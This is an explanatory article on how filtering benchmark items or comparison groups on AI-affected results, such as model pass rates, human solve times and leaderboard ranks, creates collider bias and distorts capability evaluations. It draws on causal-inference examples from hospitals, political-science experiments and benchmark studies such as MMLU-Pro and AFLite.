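# Post-treatment filtering and collider bias in AI capability evaluations

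## What does it mean to filter an evaluation by something the AI affects?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, usually by scoring it on a fixed set of tasks. Post-treatment filtering means choosing those tasks, or the people and results to compare, based on something the AI has already affected. For example, test builders discard questions that current models answer correctly, or rate a task's difficulty by how long people took, even though some of them had an AI assistant. Statisticians have known for decades that such choices can distort a comparison, and they call the problem selection bias or collider bias. In AI evaluation, it can make two equally able models look unequal, or make an AI system score further below people than it would on a wider choice of tasks.

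### From a pool of questions to a claim

Most evaluations of language models use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and describes each in the same terms. The builders start from a phenomenon they want to measure, turn it into a task, score the task with a metric, and use the results to make a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the answer key.

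The builders also have to choose the questions. They start with a pool of candidate questions or tasks (items) and use some rule to decide which to keep. A model's score is the share of the kept items that it gets right, while the claim usually concerns a much larger class of tasks, the target population, such as grade-school mathematics in general or the work of a software engineer. Bean and colleagues treat the items of any benchmark as a sample from that population. If builders drew them at random, the sample could represent the whole population, as an opinion poll can represent a country. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used random sampling for any of their items. In 46.2%, the builders picked at least some items by a stated rule.

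In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) distinguishes fixed rules from outcome-based filters. A fixed rule, such as "use only exam questions from after 2020", selects the same items no matter which models exist. An outcome-based filter keeps or drops items based on how people or models performed on them. For example, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, leaves out questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Those eight models were the panel, the group whose answers determine which items stay. A different panel might have produced a different test.

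Adversarial filtering removes the items a chosen model gets right, or keeps the ones it gets wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used it to build a set of very hard academic questions. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and this check screened out questions the models could answer. From more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions passed and went to expert reviewers. The final public set has 2,500 questions.

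### Treatments, outcomes and colliders

The terms for describing what such a filter does come from experiments. A treatment is the thing whose effect an investigator wants to learn, and an outcome is the result the investigator records. In a drug trial, these might be a pill and a patient's blood pressure. In a benchmark, the treatment is the model being tested, and the outcome is whether its answer is right. In an uplift trial, investigators randomly allow or forbid people to use AI and compare how they perform, so the treatment is access to AI.

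A post-treatment variable is any quantity that the treatment can change. The number of models that solved a question is post-treatment, and so is anything that depends on that number, including whether the question is still in the test. The question's subject and the year it was written are not post-treatment, because they are settled before a model reads it.

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Here, one arrow runs from model A's ability to A's answer on an item, and another runs from model B's ability to B's answer. Both answers have arrows to a fifth variable, whether the item stays in the test. This fifth variable is a collider, which means a variable with two or more causes, so called because the arrows collide there.

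Selecting on a collider makes its causes appear related even when they are independent. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, a text on genetic studies, illustrates this with the patients of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have an ear infection and 100 have a throat infection. The two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. Everyone with either infection goes to the clinic and nobody else does, so the clinic sees 190 patients. Of the 100 patients with an ear infection, 10 also have a throat infection, the same rate as in the town. All 90 patients without an ear infection have a throat infection, since otherwise they would not have come. A doctor who looked only at patients would conclude that ear infections protect against throat infections. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that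 a collider causes this bias only when an analyst conditions on it, as happens when a study includes only the clinic's patients.

### Two equal models

Suppose two models, A and B, each solve 60% of a pool of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent, so knowing that A solved an item doesn't help predict whether B did. The items then fall into four groups, according to which models solved them.

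| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| A fails | 240 | 160 | 400 |

If a builder now keeps only the 400 items that A failed and scores both models on the answers they have already given, A scores 0%, while B solves 240 of the 400 and still scores 60%. Neither model has changed, so the 60-point gap comes entirely from the choice of which model to filter against. Filtering against B instead would have produced the opposite result.

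A milder rule drops only the 360 items that both models solved. It treats the models alike, and each scores 240 out of 640, or 37.5%. But whether an item is kept depends on both models' results, so filtering on this collider introduces a correlation between them. Among the kept items, B solves none of those that A solved and 60% of those that A failed, so the two models seem to have complementary strengths. In the full pool, B solves 60% of the items whether A solved or failed them.

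Real models' failures are correlated. Some items are harder for every model, and models that share a base model or belong to the same developer's series tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose B solves 450 of the items that A solved but only 150 of those that A failed. B still scores 60% on the full pool, but only 37.5% on the items A failed. The filter now lowers both scores, though it still lowers A's more.

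Filtering with a panel of models spreads the distortion across all of them. Suppose A is one of four models, each with a 60% success rate and independent errors, and an item is kept when fewer than half of them solve it, a rule taken from a made-up example of Li's. The other three models all fail on about 64 of the 1,000 items, and these stay whatever A does. Exactly one of the three succeeds on about 288 items, where A's vote decides the outcome, so the 115 that A fails stay and the 173 that A solves are removed. All other items are removed regardless of A's answer. That leaves 179 items, of which A solves 38, or 21%, while an equally able model outside the panel would be expected to solve 60%. The own-vote penalty is the score that a panel model loses because its own answers helped to choose the items. Here it is 39 points, far more than Li measured on real benchmarks.

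The score of zero in the two-model example depends on scoring the same answers that were used to filter the questions. A model would usually score a little higher on a fresh attempt, because its answers vary between attempts. Phan and colleagues give this as the reason models scored above zero on questions that had passed their filter.

### What evaluators select on

Pass rates are the plainest case, but evaluators also rely on two other quantities that AI can move.

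| Quantity | How AI changes it | What evaluators use it to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model pass rates: how many models, or attempts, solve an item | They rise as models improve, and they depend on which models vote | Which items stay in a benchmark |
| Human solve times: how long people need for a task | People who use AI can finish sooner | How difficult a task is, and how an AI compares with people |
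| Leaderboard standings: places in a public ranking of scores | A stronger model takes a place that another held | Which models count as the best, which items still separate them, and when a benchmark is spent |

In the first and last rows, evaluators are measuring the AI. In the middle row, AI can also influence the human data they compare it with. People's recorded performance on an item is called a human baseline, and evaluators often treat it as fixed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by METR, a research group that tests how well AI works on its own, relies on such a baseline. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

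A model's time horizon depends on how long tasks take people, so it comes out shorter if those people have AI help. Suppose a model completes half of a set of tasks that each take an expert four hours alone and one hour with an AI assistant. The same model has a time horizon of four hours by the unaided baseline and one hour by the aided one. According to the LessWrong post *weirdml time horizons*, the people who set the baselines for RE-Bench, one of METR's task sets, were free to use language models.

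AI can also affect competition records. In capture-the-flag contests, teams race to find strings of text hidden in deliberately insecure software, and the fastest team's time, called the first solve time, seems a natural measure of a challenge's difficulty. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid et al., 2026) reports that solve times in the opening minutes of the 2026 DiceCTF contest dropped more steeply than usual. It also reports that at recent qualifying events, AI-assisted teams were first to solve mid-level cryptography challenges, in times that no unaided human could physically achieve. This evidence is observational, from competitors who watched and played in such events, and it doesn't measure how much faster the typical team became. It does show that a 2026 solve time may no longer reflect human effort alone.

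Analysts filter by leaderboard rank when they judge a benchmark by its top models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models score close to the highest level yet seen and their differences are too small to tell from chance. They compared the gap between first and fifth place with the random error expected in it, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Analysts can also use rankings to choose which problems to score. Li describes a re-analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, that rescored the top thirty entries on only the problems that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The scores spread out, but statistical tests were no better at separating neighbouring entries than before.

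### Why evaluators filter at all

Easy items cost money to run and leave little room to measure improvement. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks of questions about images and found that for 49.7% of the items, the average score across twelve models was above 90%. Running one mid-sized model through all 18 benchmarks took 775 hours of processor time. Phan and colleagues had a similar motive, since leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU.

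Suppose every model solves the same 900 of 1,000 items, and on the remaining 100, one model solves 40 and another solves 60. They score 94% and 96% on the whole test, which looks like a tie, but 40% and 60% on the hard items alone. Filtering out the easy items cuts the cost by 90% and makes the difference easy to see. It adds no evidence, because the models differ by the same 20 items in both versions. The filtered scores also don't measure how often the models succeed on the full set of tasks.

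A filtered score can therefore be correct for the kept items and wrong for the pool. The pool score equals the share of items kept times the score on them, plus the share dropped times the score on those. For model A in the earlier example, that is 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 100% = 60%. Anyone with only the filtered score needs the results on the dropped items to calculate the pool score. For Humanity's Last Exam, those results are hard to reconstruct even in principle, because the rejected questions never reached expert review and nobody checked that their answers were sound.

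Yuan and colleagues reported scores before and after filtering their own set. They removed 9,465 items that models could often answer without seeing the image, then 4,954 that nearly every panel model solved, then 1,569 with faulty answer keys, wording or scoring. Average scores were 20.3 points lower on the remaining 7,262 items than on the original pool, though the ranking of models barely changed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went from 77.3% to 65.2%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the original pool had inflated the scores. This is persuasive for the questions that need no image, since the claim is about understanding images and those items test something else. It is less persuasive for the items removed because nearly every model solved them. A question that requires the image is still part of the target population when every model answers it correctly, and leaving it out understates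 how much of that population the models can handle. The 20.3-point drop doesn't show how much each of the three filters contributed. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their selection depends on the twelve-model panel and that later models would call for a new one.

Filtering out tasks that models do well can also bias comparisons with people, because it doesn't filter out the tasks people do well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks often have this bias because their tasks were chosen for being harder for current models than for humans. They wrote their own shortest tasks, 66 small decisions and completions from software work, before seeing any AI attempt them, so model failures on these tasks did not influence the selection. The tasks take a person between one and thirty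 seconds, so they are not a representative sample of a programmer's day.

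## When does selecting on a result create bias, and when is it harmless?

Selecting on a result biases a comparison when it leaves the two sides with different kinds of cases. It is harmless when both sides keep the same cases and the claim is only about those cases, or when the analyst has measured the reasons for selection and can adjust for them. Statisticians first worked out these conditions for hospital patients, survey respondents and drug trials.

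### Hospital patients and film stars

Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, contrasted two ways of filling in the same table. A laboratory worker splits a group of animals in two, treats one half, and then counts the effects in each. Someone working from existing records sorts the cases into groups after the effects have already happened. The two tables look alike, but one built from hospital records covers only people whose illnesses brought them to the hospital.

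The usual example is gallbladder inflammation and diabetes. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains that either condition can put someone in hospital, so among inpatients gallbladder inflammation appears to go with milder diabetes. The same effect occurs in the ear, nose and throat clinic.

Elwert and Winship's 2014 review of collider bias gives an example from Hollywood, which the online text *Covariates* retells. If either talent or beauty can make an actor successful, the two seem negatively correlated among successful actors, even if they are unrelated in everyone else.

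Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) note in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* that conditioning on something the collider influences, not just on the collider itself, creates a false association. A benchmark builder who never looks at a model's answers can therefore still introduce this bias by drawing questions from an older benchmark that someone else filtered on those answers.

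### Adjusting for something the treatment changed

Analysts often condition on a post-treatment variable because they want a fairer comparison. In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, Rosenbaum (1984) asked when this helps and found no policy that is always right for observational studies, where nobody assigns the treatment at random. Adjusting only for variables fixed before treatment can bias the estimate, and so can adjusting for later ones as well. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) restate Rosenbaum's condition for safely adjusting for a later variable, which is that the variable must be as good as random among cases with the same treatment and measured background.

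In a randomised experiment the two groups start out alike on average, so conditioning on a post-treatment variable can bias a comparison that was already fair. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) checked how often political scientists do this by reading all 75 articles with experiments that three leading journals published from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them (46.7%), the researchers had conditioned on something the treatment could have changed. Sixteen articles controlled for such a variable in a statistical model, another 11 dropped participants because of one, and 8 did both. These analyses risked bias, though the treatment may not have changed every one of the variables. In nine articles, the researchers' own results showed that it had.

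Montgomery and colleagues explain the mechanism with an imaginary civics class. Suppose the class raises interest in politics, mostly among richer students, but has no effect on whether anyone votes. Richer students vote more anyway. An analyst now compares only the students whose interest is low after the class. Without the class, this group includes a fair number of richer students. With it, many of them have become interested and dropped out of the comparison, so those who remain are poorer and vote less. The class appears to put people off voting. In a simple model where the effect is the same for everyone,

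observed difference = true effect + (influence of wealth on voting × difference in average wealth between the selected groups).

The term in brackets doesn't shrink as more students take part. It can be positive or negative and of any size, and the analyst may never have measured wealth.

Montgomery and colleagues also ran a real experiment with about 1,200 people online. All read a short biography of a Colorado judge, Allison Eid, and a random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The extra line reduced support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative before reading the biography, and placed Eid on it afterwards. The researchers then split participants by the distance between the two answers. The extra line seemed to raise support by 0.257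 points among those who placed her within one point of themselves, and to cut it by 0.460 points among the rest.

The endorsement made Eid look more conservative, which changed who counted as close to her. On the seven-point scale, people in the close group averaged 4.6 if they had read the endorsement and 3.7 if they hadn't. The apparent gain therefore comes from comparing two politically different groups. Conservatives may have liked the endorsement, but this comparison can't show that.

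### When AI appears to triple the time a task takes

The same thing can happen in an uplift trial. Suppose investigators randomly assign tasks to people with or without AI. Half the tasks are easy and take 1 hour either way. The other half are hard and take 10 hours without AI and 5 hours with it. If everyone finishes, AI cuts the mean time from 5.5 hours to 3.

Now suppose people without AI abandon every hard task, and the investigators compare only finished tasks. People without AI finish only easy tasks, so their mean is 1 hour. People with AI finish everything, so their mean is still 3 hours. AI appears to triple the time, although it halved the time for half the tasks and did not slow down any task.

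Whether a task gets finished is a collider because it depends on both the task's difficulty and access to AI. Among finished tasks, those done with AI tend to be harder. They would have taken 5.5 hours on average without AI, which is 4.5 hours longer than the tasks people finished unaided. AI saves an average of 2.5 hours, but because the tasks finished with it still take two hours longer than the others, it appears to slow people down.

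To find a fair comparison, Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed sorting cases according to what would happen to them under each treatment, instead of what did happen under one. These groups are called principal strata. Treatment can't move a case from one stratum to another, because the strata are defined by the outcomes under both treatments. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives an accessible account.

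| Principal stratum | Finished with AI? | Finished without AI? | Tasks in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finished | Yes | Yes | All easy tasks |
| Finished only with AI | Yes | No | All hard tasks |
| Finished only without AI | No | Yes | None |
| Never finished | No | No | None |

Only tasks in the always-finished stratum have completion times both with and without AI. Those tasks take 1 hour either way, so AI saves no time on them. The investigators can also compare completion rates, 100% with AI and 50% without, because that comparison includes every assigned task. Neither result gives the average saving of 2.5 hours, because nobody finished the hard tasks without AI. If people gave up on the hard tasks after two hours, those times are censored, and the investigators know only that each task would have taken longer than two hours.

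In a real trial, investigators can't observe which stratum a task belongs to. One common assumption is that treatment never makes survival less likely. As *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains, survivors without treatment must then be people who would survive either way, while survivors with treatment also include people who survive only because of it. Here, the assumption means that AI never causes someone to abandon a task they would otherwise finish. Half the tasks get finished without AI and all of them with it, so half of those finished with AI must belong to the always-finished stratum. They might be the fastest half, with a mean of 1 hour, or the slowest half, with a mean of 5, so investigators can say only that the effect of AI on these tasks lies between no change and four extra hours. A difficulty rating made before the trial would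 show which tasks they are.

Rubin's example shows how much depends on such an assumption. A drug trial measures quality of life after two years, and some patients die before then. Of all patients, 20% would survive either way, and the drug raises their average score from 700 to 900. Another 40% would survive only with the drug, with an average score of 600, and 20% would survive only without it, with an average score of 800. The remaining 20% would die either way. The treated survivors average 700 and the untreated survivors 750, so the drug appears to reduce quality of life. Yet it adds 200 points for the patients who would survive either way, the only group with scores both with and without the drug, and it raises the survival rate from 40% to 60%.

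If an analyst wrongly assumes that the drug kills nobody who would have lived without it, the calculated range for its effect is −150 to 0, which excludes the true value of +200. Rubin gets the right answer by adding a pre-treatment health measurement that separates the four groups perfectly in this invented case. Real measurements would separate them less well.

An abandoned task would often have taken some definite time if the person had continued, whereas a dead patient has no quality of life to record. It is therefore reasonable to want to know the average time saved over all tasks, even though we can't learn it from the finished tasks.

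*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* criticizes principal strata because they describe an unknown subset of the population, which may be small or even empty, and because estimating effects within them can require assumptions that no experiment could test. This objection matters in the example, because the only fair comparison of completion times is limited to the easy tasks, while all the benefit of AI is in the hard ones.

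### Four problems that are easily confused

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* separates an older meaning of "selection bias", an unrepresentative sample, from a newer one, collider bias. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that selection can also substantially distort the associations within a sample. They observe that researchers readily accept that selection makes a sample unrepresentative, but often assume that it barely affects these associations. In AI evaluation, the equivalent mistake is to accept that filtering lowers scores but assume that it does not distort comparisons.

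Two further problems, circular analysis and regression to the mean, come from random variation in the results used for selection. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 500 easy items and a 40% chance of solving each of 500 hard ones, so its expected score on all 1,000 is 60%. A builder gives it one attempt at each item and keeps the failures, about 100 easy items and 300 hard ones.

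If the builder scores the model on those same answers, it gets 0%. This is circular analysis, using the same data both to choose the cases and to test them. On a fresh attempt, the model solves about 80 of the easy items and 120 of the hard ones, or 50% of the 400. The rise from 0% to 50% is regression to the mean, because some of the first failures were bad luck, which doesn't reliably repeat. The remaining gap, between 50% on the kept items and 60% on the pool, exists because filtering changed the target population to a harder set of items, so it is not a measurement error.

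Starting with 100,000 items would still give the same three scores of 0%, 50% and 60%. Making more attempts at each item would bring the first two scores together. Suppose the builder allows 1,000 attempts per item and keeps the items that the model solves less than half the time. These will almost certainly be the 500 hard items. The model scores 40% on both the old attempts and new ones, so circular analysis and regression to the mean no longer matter. But the gap between the kept items and the pool doubles to 20 points, because the filter now separates hard items from easy ones more accurately.

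Collecting more data or measuring more precisely doesn't reduce collider bias. In the trial with abandoned tasks, the comparison stays at 1 hour against 3 even with 100,000 tasks instead of 100, or with more precise timing of each task.

| Problem | What happens | With more cases | With more measurements of each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | Selection links two of its causes, so the sides of a comparison contain different cases | Stays | Stays |
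| Regression to the mean | Cases chosen for an extreme, noisy result come out less extreme next time | Stays | Shrinks |
| Circular analysis | The results that chose the cases are also used to test them | Stays | Shrinks, and fresh results remove it |
| Change of target population | A result is right for the selected cases but not for the wider class | Stays | Stays, and can grow |

Changing the target population can change the estimated effect even without a collider. Suppose an expert rates the tasks' difficulty in advance and the investigators run the trial only on those rated hard. AI saves 5 hours per task on these, but it would save nothing on the easy tasks and an average of 2.5 hours per task over the whole pool. Each figure is right for its own set of tasks. *Invited Commentary: Selection Bias Without Colliders* (2017) makes the general point that selecting on something unrelated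 to the treatment can still bias an estimate when the treatment has a real effect.

Checking for colliders is therefore not enough, whether one is selecting on a result or adjusting for a variable statistically. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression Coefficients* (Shimokawa, 2025) describes a variable that is not a collider but that the treatment influences through an intermediate step. Adjusting for this variable still distorts the estimate of the treatment's effect through that step.

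### When selection does no harm

A filter does no harm if the claim is only about the filtered set. "This model solves half of these 400 questions" can be accurate if the score comes from fresh answers. When the claim compares two models or two groups of people, it must also use the same cases for both, as when two models answer the same 400 questions. The finished tasks in the example above don't meet this condition because each group finished a different set.

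Selection is also harmless if, after the analyst adjusts for its measured causes, it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that people without AI abandon a random 90% of the hard tasks instead of all of them. Out of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, they finish all the easy ones and 5 hard ones, with a mean of about 1.8 hours. AI still looks slower, with a mean of 3 hours. But if someone rated each task's difficulty before the trial, the investigators can compare tasks of the same difficulty. Easy tasks take 1 hour in both groups, and hard tasks take 10 hours without AI and 5 with it. Weighting the two types equally, as in the original pool, gives the true means of 5.5 hours without AI and 3 with it.

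This works only if, among the hard tasks, whether people give up is unrelated to how long the task would have taken. If people abandon the longest ones, unaided work will look faster than it is, based on the five that remain. The method also requires some finished hard tasks in each group, so it doesn't work for the original example.

Adjusting for a measured cause of selection can remove collider bias without making the sample representative. *Target Trial Emulation and Bias Through Missing Eligibility Data* examines a study of palivizumab, a drug meant to reduce infants' risk of needing hospital care for respiratory illness. Some records lacked the information needed to determine an infant's eligibility. Using only complete records created a false association between two causes of the missing information. Adjusting for either cause removes this collider bias, but the paper treats selection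 bias as a separate source of error.

It is safest to select on a variable measured before treatment, but with human participants, the measurement itself can affect how they respond to the treatment. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off using a survey experiment by Horowitz and Klaus in Kenya's Rift Valley. Participants heard a campaign speech, which in some versions raised the issue of land rights. Horowitz and Klaus wanted to know whether the land appeal worked better on people who felt insecure about their own land. If they asked about this before the speech, the question could make everyone think about land (priming) and weaken the appeal's apparent effect. If they asked afterwards, the speech could already have changed how secure people felt.

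Horowitz and Klaus randomly varied whether the question about insecurity came before or after the appeal. Whichever way Blackwell and colleagues grouped the data, the appeal seemed to work better on people who felt insecure, by 25 to 50 percentage points. But Blackwell and colleagues prove that researchers can't determine even the direction of this difference without added assumptions, whether they ask the question first, ask it afterwards or randomise the order. One such assumption is that being asked early can shift people's support for the candidate in only one direction.

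That result describes the worst case, in which a single question about land could turn every supporter into an opponent and vice versa. Blackwell and colleagues also cite two recent studies, by Albertson and Jessee and by Sheagley and Clifford, in which the timing of the question made little difference, but they caution that this may not hold in other experiments. Still, where a treatment clearly changes a variable, measuring the variable before treatment seems less risky. In trials with software developers, someone other than the participant could rate the tasks, which would avoid priming the participant. Benchmark questions don't pose this dilemma, because rating a question in advance doesn't change it.

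### Comparing answers to different questions

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) encountered both forms of post-treatment conditioning, statistical adjustment and selection, in one evaluation. Han trained a model to write Korean in a shorter, plainer style, then trained that version further for safety.

Han encountered the adjustment problem with financial advice. After the style training, the model's responses were far shorter and included required warnings, such as the risk of losing the money invested, about 22 percentage points less often than the original's. When Han used a regression to adjust for length, the estimated effect of the training changed sign. Han discarded this analysis because the training had changed the length, and instead told each version how long its responses should be. At 400 and 800 characters, the style-trained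 version was 3 to 5 percentage points behind the original. At 100 and 200 characters, there was no clear difference. Assigning the length avoids selecting on or adjusting for a length that the training produced.

The selection problem arose with KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. Some of its questions give too little information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown", and a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The style-trained version gave stereotyped answers to 17.16% of these ambiguous questions, and the safety-trained version to 6.70%. But among the answers that named someone, the stereotyped share rose from 86.23% to 93.04%. Anyone who looked only at that share would conclude that safety training had made the model more prone to stereotypes.

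The two versions had answered different sets of questions. The style-trained version answered 1,620 and the safety-trained version 575, and only 34.6% of the questions answered by at least one version were answered by both. Safety training had made the model decline more often, especially on questions that had previously drawn the opposite of a stereotyped answer. It declined 75% of those, compared with 59% of the questions that had drawn a stereotyped answer. This raised the stereotyped share of the remaining answers, although the model gave hardly any new stereotyped answers.

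A patient can receive only one treatment at a time, but Han could put every question to both versions. Han could therefore directly observe the stratum that Rubin has to infer, the cases with an outcome under both treatments. By Han's counts, the style-trained version gave stereotyped answers to 527 of the 564 questions in this stratum, and the safety-trained version to 524.

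## How does removing questions that models answer correctly change their ranking?

Removing the questions that models answer correctly usually lowers every model's score, but it lowers scores most for the panel, the models whose answers decided which questions to remove. On real benchmarks this extra loss has been a few points or less, and it shrinks as the panel grows. A few points can reverse the order of two models with close scores, but in the released benchmarks that researchers have rechecked, most clear changes of order involve models related to the panel or models whose scores the filter had lowered to chance level.

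### Filtering against one model

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes the items that one chosen model, the adversary, can answer easily. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested it in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa, a language model, scored 72.0% on SNLI when it saw only the second sentence of each pair. Guessing would score about a third, so the wording was giving answers away. AFLite is meant to find such items without anyone having to identify the giveaway first.

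It works as follows:

1. Train the adversary on a small sample of the data (a tenth, for SNLI) and set that sample aside.
2. Use the adversary to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Split the items at random into two parts, train a very simple classifier on one part, and let it predict the answers in the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right. If 50 classifiers predict an item's answer and 45 get it right, the item scores 0.9.
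5. Remove the most predictable items, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a cutoff. Return to step 3 with the items that are left, and stop when too few reach the cutoff or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

When RoBERTa was the adversary, the accuracy of the RoBERTa version that saw only the second sentence fell to 48.5%, so the filter removed many of the giveaways. Human annotators' accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove some genuinely easy items.

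They repeated the filtering with three adversaries. One of them, ESIM, is an older and weaker design than BERT and RoBERTa.

| Model tested | Unfiltered SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them change. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on the unfiltered data, by 9.6 when BERT is the adversary and by 5.6 when RoBERTa is. We would expect this pattern if each adversary's filter hurts the adversary most. However, Le Bras and colleagues also trained the models on filtered data, so the training sets differ between columns and the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

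Phang, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) by filtering only the evaluation items. They trained each tested model on the full training set. They ran AFLite with 18 adversaries on four datasets, two of sentence pairs like those in SNLI and two of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. On MNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

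The ranking of the 18 models varied with the adversary. On the two sentence-pair sets, strong adversaries distorted it badly. On the multiple-choice sets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. Phang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The filter may make the test unreliable for comparing models, or it may leave so many hard items that models are mostly guessing, which would make their order partly luck. The second explanation fits the sentence-pair results, where all the models scored between 35% and 45%, close to the 33% or so expected from guessing.

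Phang and colleagues also compared each model's rank on the unfiltered items with its rank after filtering with an adversary from the same pretrained base model. No model rose, and all fell, typically by several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall. Luck doesn't explain these drops, because the adversary and the tested model were separately trained copies and the tested model's own answers had not influenced the filter. The disadvantage came from the base model they shared.

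Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in ANLI, a test whose writers tried to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds that model was RoBERTa-Large, which scored markedly below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. Because they had so few tests of this kind to examine, they drew no firm conclusion about them. In their experiments, AFLite also kept a disproportionate share of items whose annotators had disagreed about the answer.

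The models in these experiments have at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and they needed special training for each task. The results are best read as early evidence that filtering questions with one model can penalise related models. They give little indication of how large the penalty is for current systems.

### Filtering by a panel's vote

Phang and colleagues suggested that filtering questions with several models might spread the resulting disadvantage among them. Some later benchmarks filter by how many models answer a question correctly. For *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran eight models on the original MMLU questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four answered correctly. They then added questions from other sources, raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, and had experts review the result. BigCodeBench-Hard,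 a subset of the programming test BigCodeBench, has a similar rule among its criteria: fewer than half of a panel of models must solve the task.

Several of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro were closely related. Four were Llama-2 models, in two sizes, each with and without chat training. Two more were versions of Yi-6B, and the others were Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. A question was removed only if at least five models answered it correctly, so any question that all four Llama-2 models failed was kept, even if the other four all answered it correctly. No other family had enough models to guarantee this on its own.

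### Why a model's own vote cannot help it

Li proves that, under a threshold rule like these, joining the panel can never raise a model's score on the kept items, provided that the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. The proof compares two panels that differ in one member, such as MMLU-Pro's panel with an outside model, U, in the last seat and the same panel with model M in U's place.

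The swap changes the result only when exactly four of the other seven models are right, so that the last vote decides, and M and U disagree. There are two ways for this to happen:

- M fails the question and U solves it. U's vote would have removed it, and M's vote keeps it. Call the number of such questions *e*, for those that enter.
- M solves the question and U fails it. U's vote would have kept it, and M's vote removes it. Call the number of these *l*, for those that leave.

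So when M joins, the test gains *e* questions that M fails and loses *l* questions that M solves. Both changes work against M. If the test had *N* questions before the swap and M solved *S* of them,

M's new score = (*S* − *l*) / (*N* − *l* + *e*).

Suppose the test has 100 questions with U on the panel, M solves 40 of them, and *e* and *l* are both 10. After the swap the test still has 100 questions, but M solves only 30, so its score falls from 40% to 30% without any change in its answers.

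If U scored 30% while on the panel, the same swap raises its score to 40%, because the test loses 10 questions that U fails and gains 10 that it solves. Replacing U with M on the panel therefore turns M's ten-point lead over U into a ten-point deficit.

Li's proof establishes the direction of the effect on M but not its size. If M's vote never changes which questions are kept, *e* and *l* are both zero and so is the effect. The proof also does not cover the score of a third model, or M's score if it answers the questions again. Those scores depend on how often the third model, or M on its new attempt, correctly answers the questions that enter and leave.

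### How large the penalty is

To measure the own-vote penalty, Li used stored results from BigCodeBench and MMLU and drew 100 random panels of each size. Li replaced each tested panel member with an outside model and recorded how much the tested member's score on the kept items rose. Replacing any member can change the difficulty of the kept items, so Li calculated the penalty by subtracting from this rise the change in the tested member's score when the same outside model replaced a different member.

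On BigCodeBench, the effect averaged 4.07 points with eight models on the panel (95% interval 3.71 to 4.37) and 0.39 points with 96. On MMLU, using MMLU-Pro's rule, it averaged 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. The effect was 39 points in the invented four-model example, partly because the panel was smaller and partly because its members' errors were independent, which makes a single vote decisive more often.

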